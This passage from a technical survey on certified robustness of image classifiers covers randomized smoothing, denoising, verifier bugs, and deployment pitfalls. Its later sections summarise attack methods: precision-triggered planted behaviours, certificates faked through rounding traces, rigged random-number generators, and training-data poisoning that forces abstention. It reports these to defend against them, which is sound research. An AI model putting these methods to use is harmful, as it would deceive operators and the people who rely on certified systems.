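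Noise drawn uniformly from a cube certifies an ℓ∞ radius that shrinks as 1/d, where d is the input dimension, even though the ℓ∞ ball is itself a cube. With σ = 0.5, the radius is at most 0.003/255 on ImageNet. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) derives which shape of noise suits each norm. Cubes are best against ℓ1 attacks, and uniform noise raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 from 48% to 55%. Against ℓ∞ attacks in high dimensions, spheres are close to the best, which favours Gaussian noise.

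Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption of independence. They require only that the guarantee hold for every base classifier whose top class leads the vote by more than some margin δ. If the noise around x and the noise around x′ were easy to tell apart, some base classifier could do so and change its answer, so the noise has to be large enough to blur the two. For an ℓ∞ radius r, its average variance per value must be at least

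r²·d·(1 − δ) / (800δ²).

For r = 8/255, δ = 0.5 and ImageNet-sized images, the inequality requires a standard deviation σ of at least 0.61 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Some ImageNet networks already work with σ = 1, so the inequality alone does not rule out a useful certificate. However, Gaussian noise would need σ = 18 for the same guarantee. The theorem shows that the noise must grow as √d, but the smallest σ known to give this guarantee is about 30 times the theorem's minimum.

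Yang and colleagues' result is the most general because it lets the noise distribution depend on the input. Besides robustness, it requires that any two inputs at least 1 apart remain distinguishable after smoothing. They call this assumption very mild, but in the ℓ∞ norm two photographs are 1 apart if a single value changes from 0 to 1, and a useful classifier doesn't need to distinguish them.

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a bound with a factor of 1/√d for ℓ2 as well. The bound is 5/√d times the radius of a ball that holds a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise, that radius grows roughly as σ√d, which cancels the 1/√d, so the limit stays near 5σ in any dimension.

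Higher resolution also need not reduce the certified radius. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) cites an argument by Cohen and colleagues that larger images tolerate more noise. Doubling a photograph's width and height quadruples d, but averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so σ can double without making the photograph harder to recognise. The ℓ2 radius then doubles and the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. In practice, researchers use similar values of σ on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the same ℓ2 radius corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius seven times smaller on ImageNet.

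### Proving more than the vote share allows

All three theorems limit what a proof can conclude from vote shares, but they don't show that smoothed classifiers are vulnerable. In the earlier example, f returned B only on a short interval around x, and g returned A everywhere. The certified radius was still only 0.25σ, because a half-space classifier could have the same vote share of 0.6.

A second measurement can distinguish the two classifiers. If the defender doubles the noise, A's share rises to 0.79 with the interval but falls to 0.55 with the half-space. A proof that uses both shares can exclude the half-space and certify more than 0.25σ. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) follows this approach, and *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) studies theoretically how to get around the limits. The second measurement requires no new assumption about the attacker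 or the inputs, but it takes more runs of the network, and the confidence bounds on both shares must hold at once. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier method that uses many more statistics of the base classifier and is 100 times slower.

One could also count only attacks that produce valid images, with every value between 0 and 1. The added assumption is easy to check, but it hardly helps against ℓ∞ attacks. Raising every value by 8/255 gives a valid image unless some values are already close to 1, so the attack in the proof by Kumar and colleagues is usually still allowed.

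The feasible-set analysis by Khilji and colleagues filters the defender's noisy copies instead of restricting the attacker's inputs. They prove that the ordinary radius formula remains valid for the surviving copies if the filter keeps a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The valid images form such a region, so a defender could redraw every noisy value outside the range from 0 to 1 and certify as usual. For other filters, the defender has to count the discarded copies or prove a bound on how widely the surviving ones spread.

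So far, filtering has not produced larger certificates than ordinary smoothing. In one experiment with 2,000 images similar to CIFAR-10's, the better of two valid methods for a filtered classifier certified 381 images at radius 0.5, while ordinary smoothing certified 529. With a released confidence filter on CIFAR-10, the invalid formula gave 60% certified accuracy at the same radius, but a valid one gave 32%, less than the 39% from ordinary smoothing.

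### Better base classifiers

The largest gains have come from base classifiers that cope better with noise. One approach, denoised smoothing, removes the noise from each copy before classifying it. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, describe the version that uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to predict the noise in a picture:

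1. Add Gaussian noise to the image, as in ordinary smoothing.
2. Rescale the noisy copy and find the step of the diffusion process whose noise level matches σ.
3. Have the diffusion model predict the noise, and subtract the prediction in a single step.
4. Classify the result.

If η is the true noise and η̂ the predicted noise, the classifier receives x + η − η̂, so any error in the prediction remains in the image. Images with these errors look unlike the classifier's training data, so earlier work fine-tuned the classifier on denoised images. Hedayatnia and colleagues also adjust the noise during training to make the denoised image as hard to classify as possible. They certify with ordinary random noise, so the adjustment does not affect the guarantee.

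More denoising steps are not necessarily better. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) explains that each extra random step adds its own noise, which makes the votes more variable. Classifying five denoised versions instead of one for each noisy copy raised certified accuracy but lowered ordinary accuracy.

The table shows certified accuracy at two ℓ2 radii. The first row uses no denoiser, and the next three use diffusion models.

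| Method | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training (Cohen and colleagues, 2019) | 49% | 37% | 43% | 22% |
| Denoising, ordinary classifier (2022) | 62% | 54% | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Denoising, fine-tuned classifier (2022) | 68% | 59% | 57.0% | 42.8% |
| Denoising, trained on adjusted noise (Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025) | 74% | 64% | 62.8% | 46.6% |

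The 74% on ImageNet comes from only 100 images, so its margin of error is about nine percentage points, and it beats the row above by six images. The CIFAR-10 results use 500 images. A 2019 method that trains on attacks against the smoothed classifier is slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 at an attack size of 0.5, with 63.4%, but falls behind at 1.0, with 39.6%.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports 78.4% on CIFAR-10 and 58.9% on ImageNet at radius 0.5 for UCAN, a 2025 method that adds different amounts of noise to different pixels. Uneven noise certifies an ellipsoid instead of a ball, so these figures are comparable with those in the table only if the radius is that of the largest ball inside the ellipsoid.

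*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports certified accuracy of 55.6% on ImageNet and 56.7% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, and 41.1% and 36.8% at radius 1.0. The network has random components and no denoiser. Some of the results at larger radii are doubtful. With σ = 0.25, the paper reports 29.7% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5, or 6σ, which would take about seven billion unanimous votes per image. It also offers a certificate that needs no such vote, based on the claim that the whole network can at most double the size of a change. But the paper's argument establishes a factor of two only for each block, and two such blocks in a row could multiply a change by four.

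Better base classifiers have made smoothing competitive with deterministic certification against ℓ∞ attacks on small images. The 62.8% on CIFAR-10 also holds for ℓ∞ attacks of up to 2.3/255, close to the 66.04% that α,β-CROWN certified at 2/255 for a network trained to be verifiable. The deterministic method still leads at 8/255, with 35.49%, while the network of Dhar and colleagues certifies only 23.4% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, which converts to 6.9/255 in ℓ∞. On ImageNet, even an ℓ2 radius of 3.0, at which Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 29%, converts to just under 2/255.

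### The cost of a vote

Certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 noisy copies took Cohen and colleagues about 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. *RRISE* calculates that certifying the 50,000 standard test images would take over 1,500 hours. Denoising adds more time because every copy also passes through the diffusion model, which has 552 million parameters in the ImageNet experiments above. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap single-board computer, certifying one CIFAR-10 image with a compact network takes over 11 minutes.

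Most of the 100,000 copies add little to the radius. In the earlier example with 99% of the sampled votes and σ = 0.5, cutting the number of copies from 100,000 to 10,000 lowers the certified radius only from 1.145 to 1.11. The radius is 0.99 with 1,000 copies and 0.67 with 100. Large samples matter mainly for certifying radii close to the 3.8σ ceiling.

A defender can therefore save a lot of computation by sampling less, and the guarantee remains valid if the confidence bound accounts for how the sample size was chosen. *RRISE* lists methods that stop early, use fewer noisy copies for easy images, or reuse results from a related network. In the experiments in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing*, one early-stopping method cut the time per ImageNet image from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds without lowering certified accuracy at radius 0.5.

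*RRISE* replaces the vote with a single run of a second network, the surrogate, trained to predict the vote shares from the clean image. A calibration step finds an offset to subtract from the surrogate's top share so that the result is seldom too high. The certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of that from real sampling, and after about 100,000 queries the method has saved as much computation as its training used.

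The saving comes with a weaker guarantee. It is only marginal, meaning that it holds on average rather than for each image, and it requires the calibration images to come from the same distribution as future inputs, which attacked images do not. Because the surrogate is an ordinary network, an attacker can search for an image on which it confidently predicts the wrong class, and calibration on clean images does not limit how often this search succeeds. Proxy certificates avoid the problem by running the proxy on a noisy copy of the image, which lets the smoothing theorem bound the attacker's influence.

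### Laplace-bridged smoothing

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* replaces most of the sampling with a calculation:

1. Run the network once on the clean image and compute how its internal features change with the input.
2. Treat the features as a linear function of the noise. The class scores then follow a Gaussian distribution, whose spread comes from the noise and from uncertainty about the last layer's weights.
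3. Replace this with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of class probabilities. The formula for this step (the "Laplace bridge") ignores correlations between the class scores.
4. Draw 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution and count how often A has the highest probability.
5. Apply the Clopper–Pearson bound and the usual radius formula.

Drawing from the Dirichlet distribution takes almost no time, because it doesn't involve the network. Certification took 0.7 seconds instead of 9.8 for a CIFAR-10 image and 10.8 instead of 123.5 for an ImageNet image. On the Raspberry Pi, it took 1.4 seconds instead of 691.

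The paper states that the method preserves smoothing's formal guarantee, but steps 2 and 3 add distributional assumptions that the original theorem does not need. The Clopper–Pearson bound covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, so the radius does not account for the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. A theorem in the paper bounds the error of step 3, up to an unspecified constant, when the spread of the scores is small, but it does not bound the error of treating the network as linear. The linear approximation is accurate for small changes, whereas noise with σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image by an ℓ2 distance of about 28.

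The approximation can fail badly, even in one dimension. Suppose f returns A within 0.1 of x and B everywhere else, and its scores are flat at x. The linear model implies that noise hardly ever changes the answer, so the method certifies A with a radius close to 3.8σ. But with σ = 0.5, f actually returns A on only 16% of noisy copies, so g returns B.

The paper's results suggest this happens on a large scale. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, real sampling with σ = 0.5 certified 0.8% of images at radius 0.5, and the Laplace method certified 81.1%. A radius of 0.5 requires a vote share of at least 84%, and 100,000 real votes measure the share to within half a percentage point. If the two networks behave alike, about 80% of the images were certified for a vote share they did not have. The difference probably arises because the calculation describes a much more stable network than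 the real one, although the paper presents the difference as an improvement in certified accuracy.

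## Whether the guarantees survive deployment

The theorems behind certificates assume exact real arithmetic, and smoothing also assumes perfect Gaussian noise. In deployment, computers round numbers, generate pseudorandom noise, and answer many queries about inputs that an attacker may already have altered. Better engineering can remove some of the resulting faults without changing the guarantee, but for others the operator must state a different guarantee.

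### False proofs from rounding

A standard double-precision number holds about 16 significant digits, so nearly every operation rounds its result, and a certified radius computed this way can be slightly larger than the true one. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for adversarial examples in this gap. For randomly generated linear classifiers, where the exact radius is the distance to the decision boundary, they found a misclassified input inside the computed radius in about half of cases. For linear classifiers trained to tell two MNIST digits apart, they succeeded on up to 23% of test images. In one case the radius was 333.6087764918925 and the attack's size was 333.6087764918924. Most of these successes also relied on rounding in the measured size of the attack. When the attack's true size had to be within the radius, the highest success rate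 on MNIST was 0.16%.

They also ran two verifiers at radii where they already had an adversarial example. β-CROWN, a version of CROWN that splits neurons, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images for a tiny network. A verifier based on mixed-integer programming, an optimization method that handles yes-or-no variables, wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images for an ordinary digit classifier with 100 hidden neurons. Each test took place at the edge of the safe region, where a tiny error is enough to cause a wrong certification, so these rates don't show how often a verifier errs in normal use.

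Interval arithmetic is a sound way to protect the certified radius from rounding errors. It replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and always rounds outwards, so the true value stays between them. When Jin and colleagues reported the lower limit as the radius, the success rate of their attack on random linear classifiers fell from about 50% to zero. This repair is purely an engineering change, and in most cases it shortens the radius only slightly. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius is not sound, because rounding errors grow with the number of operations and the size of the numbers. For one linear classifier with very large inputs, the error reached about 1,000.

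### Testing verifiers on problems with known answers

Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs, which are hard to find when the correct answers to the test problems are unknown. The organisers of the annual verification competition settle some disagreements between verifiers by majority vote. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) instead builds 225 problems in which the network is robust by design, and tests five leading verifiers on them with a limit of ten minutes per problem.

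| Verifier | Correctly proved robust | Wrongly called non-robust | No answer or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 35 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 65 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 98 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 122 |

Eight of the 773 definite answers were wrong. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances, for example when they set the radius to 99.9% of the largest safe one. They describe all 225 labels as proved, but 53 depend on numerical calculations. Of these, 31 rely on a radius from an optimization solver, and 22 rely on a search from random starting points that found no failure. These 53 labels could be wrong in close cases.

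All eight errors were false alarms, which are less dangerous than false proofs of robustness. A test set of robust networks cannot reveal false proofs, but a separate test on non-robust networks did. One verifier, which the paper does not name, had a bug that affected properties with several possible kinds of failure. A preprocessing step reported only the result for the last kind it checked, so the tool could declare a network safe after finding a failure of an earlier kind. The developers have since fixed the bug.

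### The deployed network is a different function

Even a bug-free verifier usually proves a property of an idealised network that calculates with real numbers. The deployed network can give different outputs, because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ equals 0 when calculated from left to right, but 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. The order depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed at once.

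Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that a malicious supplier could plant behaviours in a network that appear only at a certain numerical precision or with certain orders of addition. One of their MNIST classifiers classified 98.11% of test images correctly on a graphics card in batches of ten, but only 0.11% when it received them one at a time.

They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on networks with four different planted behaviours. Every configuration caught the behaviour in the batch-size example, but six missed a second one and all ten missed the other two. One of those two appeared in none of the eight environments tested, so its danger is still theoretical. The other cut accuracy to 0.11% whenever the network ran at the wrong precision.

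Verifying with exact arithmetic does not help, because the proof then applies to the idealised network rather than the deployed one. Interval arithmetic covers the deployed network if the verifier uses that network's precision, rounding rules and order of additions. On many systems the order varies from run to run, so the verifier must cover every possible order. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. Fixing the order makes the problem manageable, but the proof then covers the network only on that hardware and software. For networks without planted behaviours, a different order typically changes the outputs by tiny amounts, which matter mainly for inputs very close to the decision boundary.

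### Noise that reveals the original image

Rounding causes a more fundamental problem for smoothing. The theorem works because the noisy copies of x and x′ overlap, so the votes at x carry information about the votes at x′. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, showed that this overlap can almost disappear on a computer. When software adds noise to a pixel value and rounds the sum, the last digits of the result rule out some starting values. One value reveals little about the original image, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which together can distinguish two very similar images. For typical images, Voráček and Hein constructed a second image that differs by at most two brightness steps per value. A noisy copy of the first has at most about a 2 in 10 million chance of also being a possible noisy copy of the second.

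A base classifier can be designed to detect these traces. In an example with a single input value, the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26, but the smoothed classifier's answer changes at a distance of 0.82. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images sorted into two classes, Voráček and Hein built a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at a radius of 3, even though every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a dishonest company could fake certificates this way for a test set it knows in advance, much as carmakers cheated in diesel emissions tests.

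The repair makes rounding part of the base classifier, which the smoothing theorem allows because it holds for any f. If f first rounds every value to a whole brightness step, the software can draw the rounded noisy value directly instead of adding noise. There are only finitely many such values, so the software can compute their probabilities in advance with exact arithmetic, and sampling needs only fair coin flips. In the example with one input value, the repaired procedure certifies a radius of only 0.6.

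The repaired and standard procedures gave certified accuracies within one percentage point of each other for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. Rounding has therefore probably not inflated results much for honestly trained networks, although Voráček and Hein note that the lack of a counterexample is not proof.

The repair takes almost no extra time if the software generates the noise once and reuses it for every image. With fresh noise for each image, certification took 31.7 seconds instead of 9.8 on CIFAR-10, and 129 seconds instead of 8.7 on ImageNet. Reuse is acceptable for certifying a fixed test set, where its only drawback is that errors on different images are no longer independent. But a deployed system needs fresh noise for each query, so at the ImageNet speeds, a vote over 100 copies would take about 1.3 seconds instead of 0.09.

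### Rigged random numbers

The repaired procedure still depends on a trustworthy source of random numbers. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) consider an attacker who controls the random-number generator, for instance through a cloud provider or a software library. The US National Security Agency previously promoted a backdoored generator, which became the default in a widely used cryptography library.

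In one study, researchers altered the default random number generator of the numerical library NumPy so that its noise was no longer Gaussian, then certified 500 CIFAR-10 images. Among images whose predicted class did not change, the most damaging version more than doubled the certified radius for 18%. It inflated one radius 81-fold, but no radius can exceed 0.80 with 10,000 samples and σ = 0.25, so the original must have been below 0.01. The doublings are more dangerous, since attacks of up to twice the certified radius succeeded 53% of the time in experiments by Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet.

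Crude tampering is easy to notice. Replacing the Gaussian noise with uniform noise cut the number of correct predictions from 374 to 140. The subtler changes to the generator barely affected accuracy, and randomness tests from the US standards agency NIST did not detect them at their default settings. Those tests check streams of bits for patterns, whereas a certificate needs noise with a particular distribution. Dahiya and colleagues call for standards that cover such uses. The theorem needs no change, but the user has to trust the source of the noise. One check is to repeat some certifications with an independent generator and compare the radii.

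### Many certificates and repeated attempts

Even with perfect noise, each smoothing certificate has a probability of up to δ of being false. At δ = 0.001, the probability that 500 independent certificates include at least one false one can be as high as

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

If the certificates share the same noise, their errors may be dependent, and the limit rises to 500 × 0.001, or 50%.

One false certificate changes a certified accuracy measured on 500 images by only 0.2 percentage points, and with independent noise the chance of more than three false certificates is below 0.2%. But someone who relies on every certificate being true needs the Bonferroni correction, which sets δ to 0.001/500, or 0.000002, for each image. Zargarbashi and colleagues divide the allowed error probability among their calibration images in the same way when they use sampling to estimate a probability for each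 image. The correction reduces the certified radius only slightly, for example from 1.145 to 1.136 for an image with 99,000 of 100,000 votes and σ = 0.5.

A deployed system can keep its total error probability below δ, even if the number of queries isn't known in advance, by allowing query number i an error probability of 0.6δ/i². At the millionth query, 100,000 unanimous votes would still certify a radius of 3.39σ, compared with 3.81σ without the correction. The guarantee also holds against an attacker who chooses each input after seeing the earlier answers, as long as the system draws fresh noise for each query.

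Without a correction, an attacker can keep trying until the sampling gives a wrong result. This probably explains why Jin and colleagues reported that their rounding attack defeated smoothing on up to 21.11% of certified MNIST images, a result Voráček and Hein could not reproduce. Voráček and Hein object that the attack tried many altered images and accepted a wrong majority vote as success without checking whether the vote was due to chance. The original figures support the objection. At the same noise level, the success rate fell to 4.79% when each vote used 10,000 copies instead of 100, and using more copies reduces sampling error but does not affect rounding.

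A single chance error may be enough for an attacker, for example if it unlocks a door. Retrying works best when the vote on the attacked image is nearly tied, so the operator can guard against it by promising the smaller radius that Cohen and colleagues suggest, within which the right class keeps a clear lead. For example, if there are two classes and the right one is guaranteed at least three quarters of the expected vote, a vote of 100 copies at δ = 0.001 returns the wrong class with a probability below 10⁻¹⁶ per attempt.

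### Clean test images and received images

Researchers usually certify clean test images, but a deployed system receives an image x̃ that an attacker may already have altered, and has no access to the original x. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, call certifying test data offline certification and certifying inputs received in deployment online certification. Offline certification estimates how often future predictions will withstand attack, provided future inputs resemble the test data. It does not show whether the prediction for a particular received image can be trusted.

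Online certification checks the ball around the received image x̃. If the attack was no larger than r, the original is within distance r of x̃, so a certificate of radius r shows that both images get the same answer. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that for some attacks, the certificate must cover the reverse changes. If the attacker can insert words into a text, for instance, the certificate for the received text has to cover deletions.

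Online certification is harder to pass because an attack of size r can reduce the smoothing radius from R at the clean image to R − r at the received image. Ignoring sampling error, the system is therefore sure to certify r after the attack only if R is at least 2r. With σ = 0.5, Cohen and colleagues correctly classified and certified 46% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0. A system that requires a certified radius of 0.5 for every received image is therefore guaranteed to answer correctly under attacks of up to that size for only 37% of images.

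An online certificate shows only that a manipulation within the limit could not have changed the answer. Lorenz and colleagues overstate this when they write that it guarantees that nobody manipulated the input. An attacker who ignores the limit can replace a photograph of a stop sign with one of a speed-limit sign and receive a valid certificate for the wrong sign. No software repair can fix this, because showing that an answer withstands manipulation within the limit does not show that the input is authentic.

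### Attacks that make the system abstain

A system that certifies online has to abstain when it finds no certificate and pass the input to a fallback, such as a human reviewer. Lorenz and colleagues show how an attacker can exploit this by planting a backdoor during training. The network stays accurate and certifiable on ordinary inputs, but when the attacker adds a trigger, the certifier finds no certificate and the system abstains. A sticker on a road sign could force drivers to take over from self-driving cars, and a snippet of code in many apps could overwhelm an app store's malware reviewers.

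If the system abstains on a share a of inputs, the average cost per input is

cost of the model + a × cost of the fallback.

Human review can easily cost a thousand times as much as running the model. At that ratio, raising a, the fraction of inputs sent to review, from 5% to 85% would multiply the average cost per input by about 17.

An attacker can plant a backdoor that makes a network harder to certify on images containing a trigger, either by supplying the trained model or by adding images with the trigger and random labels to the training data. Adding poisoned images equal to 1% of the training set reduced the certified share by up to 95 percentage points. For one MNIST network with adversarial training, the verifier certified 91.5% of normal images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02, but 15.7% of images with a small white square in the corner. Existing defences against backdoors had little or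 no effect.

Poisoning was less effective at causing abstentions when the network was trained to maximise certified robustness directly. At a radius of 0.05, the verifier still certified 93.6% of the images with the trigger. But accuracy on these images averaged 8.8% across the five radii tested, so more than half of those certificates must have been for wrong answers. These certificates could still be valid, since a certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable.

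An attacker may be able to cause abstentions without access to the training data. Moving an image towards the decision boundary can reduce its certified radius below the required size, and random noise submitted as an image may get no certificate. This is consistent with the theorems, which don't guarantee that the system will answer. The operator therefore needs a fallback that can handle the abstention rate an attacker can cause, which may be far above the rate on test images.
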